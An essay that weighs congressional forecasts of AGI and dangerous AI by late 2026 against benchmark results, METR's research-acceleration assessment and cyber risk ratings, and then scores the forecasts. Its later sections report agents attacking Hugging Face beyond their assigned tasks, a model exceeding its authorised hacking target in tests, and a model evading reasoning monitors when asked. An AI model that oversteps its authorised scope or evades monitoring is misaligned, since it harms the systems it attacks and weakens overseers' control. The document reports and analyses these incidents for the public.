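AI's abilities look most uneven when its mathematics is compared with its other work. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from a previous best bound of 240. A few days after Astra's release, the company announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Very few people could do either. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found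 that Astra trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software even as it set a record in mathematics. Someone who expected AGI to resemble a very able colleague would have predicted that such a model could easily design a usable test for METR.

Employment figures are a poor guide to whether anyone has met OpenAI's definition of AGI. The definition concerns what systems can do, and employers may take years to reorganise around a system that already exists, or cut jobs in expectation of one that doesn't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, while older workers in the same fields had done better. That fits an AI that does the simpler parts of a job. If AI could outperform people at most work, and did it cheaply, employment of experienced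 workers would probably have fallen too.

None of this covers physical work. If OpenAI's definition includes nursing, plumbing and building, as Saunders's phrase about most jobs seems to, then the forecast also depends on progress in robotics, and September 2027 looks much less likely.

### Could the last nine months change the answer?

The best argument that AGI could still be built by September 2027 is the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace lasted. Cotra works at METR but did not take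 part in the assessment.

She argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If each had contributed equally before and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, raising it from one plus one to one plus three. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to three times, which she widens to two to three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

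But finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed. For progress to be two to three times as fast, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about 12 times as fast.

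Faster research could produce better AI, which could speed up research further. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation of this feedback loop gives superintelligence within a year. AGI would then arrive close to Saunders's deadline.

There are good reasons for doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is a change in an index of test scores, so it shares the weaknesses of other tests. Cotra's own model also includes something that could slow progress, since faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Choosing which experiments to run takes judgement, and that is where the models were weakest in METR's public tests.

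Because progress is accelerating, the last quarter of the three years could bring more than a quarter of the progress. That makes AGI by September 2027 more plausible than it would seem from the results on paid work alone, though the evidence is too weak to call it likely. Even Kokotajlo, who expects very fast progress, put only an even chance on fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

### Who says that AGI has arrived?

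Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival when Astra came out. OpenAI launched the model with talk of an "AGI era", which is vaguer than claiming that Astra is AGI. The company's supporters also called Astra a leap toward AGI, which implies that AGI had not yet been reached.

OpenAI's own research figures are the strongest evidence against the bolder claim, because they show that its agents do not outperform its researchers. Two months after the launch, the company reported that the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

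An unreleased system would count towards Saunders's forecast, because he spoke of someone building AGI, not selling it. OpenAI may have better models than the ones it sells, as the Millennium Prize result shows it did in September. But the October figures come from inside the company, where researchers presumably had good models to work with, and they make it unlikely that a hidden system could already do most of the researchers' work.

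Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, led to similar claims. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had effectively reached human parity on it. According to MindStudio, the foundation's team also cautioned that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. OpenAI's set-up preserved the model's reasoning between steps, which is reasonable for a product but makes the score hard to compare with those of older models.

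*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, knowledge and memory, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5's lowest score was zero, for storing new long-term memories.

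Companies have since worked around that gap. In OpenAI's coding tool, for example, Astra can keep notes from earlier parts of a long job and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such aids can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, although an employer may not care whether a worker remembers something or looks it up. Their definition also leaves out economic value. A model could score 100% and still be too slow, costly or unreliable to outperform people at most jobs. It would then meet something like Toner's definition before it met OpenAI's.

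Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender reject the whole discussion. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (2026), they argue that the companies' summer announcements were hype, that the mathematical results were less novel than they appeared, and that talk of "rogue" models lets a company blame a product for the company's own failures. They have a point about responsibility. Their argument about mathematics is weaker, because a proof can rely heavily on earlier human work and still settle a question that people had failed to settle. Mitchell's objection, that nobody has said which tasks a general system should do, is harder to answer. The dispute over Astra illustrates it, since people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether to call the model AGI.

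### Has dangerous AI arrived?

Saunders's examples of dangerous AI were models that OpenAI would rate High for biological or cyber risk.

Companies applied that rating to biological risk within a year of the hearing, though as a precaution. In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk. It said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 that May because it could no longer rule out the danger. Both companies were unsure whether their models were dangerous, so these ratings are weaker evidence than a finding of danger would be.

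The evidence on hacking is much firmer. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that it had rated several models High for cyber risk before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was the first to reach Critical, the top grade. A model qualifies as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

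OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra in nearly the same words as the first condition. In tests without its usual safeguards, experts found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened web browsers. To make sure that Astra wasn't just repeating attacks from its training data, OpenAI also tested it on software flaws from the previous three months. Astra succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during these tests.

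This rating required OpenAI to strengthen its security and safeguards before the launch, although the company may also benefit when people think its models are powerful. The public version of Astra refuses to write working attacks, but Saunders's estimate was for something that *could* be catastrophically dangerous. A model that needs strong safeguards to stop it from breaking into critical systems seems to fit that description.

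The attack on Hugging Face showed a different danger, because nobody had asked for it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that about a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part, and that they knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. The agents had had some alignment training and had done reasonably well on alignment tests. Gebru and Bender see the incident chiefly as a failure of security. The agents' behaviour is no less worrying because better security might well have prevented the attack, since companies will keep making security mistakes.

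No catastrophe followed. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task to see whether it goes outside its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra, the newer model, never did. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way to catch bad behaviour, but OpenAI found this harder with Astra than with its predecessor when testers asked the model to evade monitoring.

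METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report suggests otherwise. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The review and OpenAI's rating are compatible because they concern different companies, months and risks. METR was considering whether Anthropic's models might cause a disaster against their developer's wishes, while a Critical rating for hacking also covers what a person could do with a model. Saunders's definition, as he gave it to the senators, included people's misuse of a model. By that definition, the kind of system he gave at least a 10% chance had probably come to exist by September 2026, within three years of either starting date. It hadn't if the definition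 is limited to a system that could bring about a catastrophe despite its developer's safeguards.

### Why can't one outcome prove a 10% forecast right?

One outcome doesn't prove that Saunders was right about dangerous AI, or that he was wrong to put its chance at only 10%. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and the forecast for that event was not a mistake just because it happened.

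Forecasters deal with this by scoring many predictions together. A common method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
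| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Luck may decide whether the person who said 10% looks brilliant or foolish on a single event, but it begins to even out over ten. If one of the ten happens, forecasts of 10% score 0.90 in total (0.81 + 9 × 0.01), while forecasts of 50% score 2.50. The totals are equal if three happen, and the 50% forecasts do better if more than three do. A forecaster's expected score is lowest when they state the probability they really believe, so they can't improve it by exaggerating or playing safe.

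A single outcome is still evidence about which forecaster to trust, but its strength depends on whether the predicted event happens. Suppose two experts seem equally trustworthy, and one puts the chance of dangerous AI within three years at 10% while the other puts it at 50%. If it arrives in that time, the odds become five to one in favor of the second expert, who gave that outcome five times the probability. If it doesn't, the odds favor the first expert by only 1.8 to one (0.9 ÷ 0.5). The senators would therefore have learned fairly little about whom to trust from three years without dangerous AI.

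Saunders is harder to score than either expert, because his wording fits any probability from 10% to just under 50%. If dangerous AI has arrived, his score is between 0.25 and 0.81, and if it hasn't, between 0.01 and 0.25. He took the possibility seriously early on and may have underrated it.

Nobody can score the two remarks about AGI this way, because Saunders gave no number for it and Toner was reporting other people's beliefs.

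### What have Toner and Saunders said since?

Toner has written more about timelines since the hearing but has not named a year of her own. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, the 2025 essay that recalled the old argument about a 10% chance by 2036, she observed that people who dismiss AGI in the next few years often now say it will take ten or twenty. Not long ago, that would have been a bold prediction. She argued that they may be right to doubt the shortest forecasts, but that even their own dates leave governments little time to prepare. In her view, anyone who thinks human-level AI is extremely unlikely within twenty years now holds a minority position and has to make the case for it.

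This is close to what she told the senators, but with a different emphasis. In 2024 she used the insiders' forecast of one to three years to get the senators' attention. By 2025 she was relying on the sceptics' later dates, which is a stronger position because it would hold even if every short forecast failed.

Saunders's best-known statement on timing is still his answer at the hearing. He mentioned five or ten years as alternatives to three, and those periods end in 2029 and 2034.

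Later in 2025, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argued that AI may long remain excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. The results of 2026 fit that description well. If this unevenness persists, AI could transform some occupations years before it can do most occupations, and experts could still disagree in September 2027 about whether anyone has built AGI.
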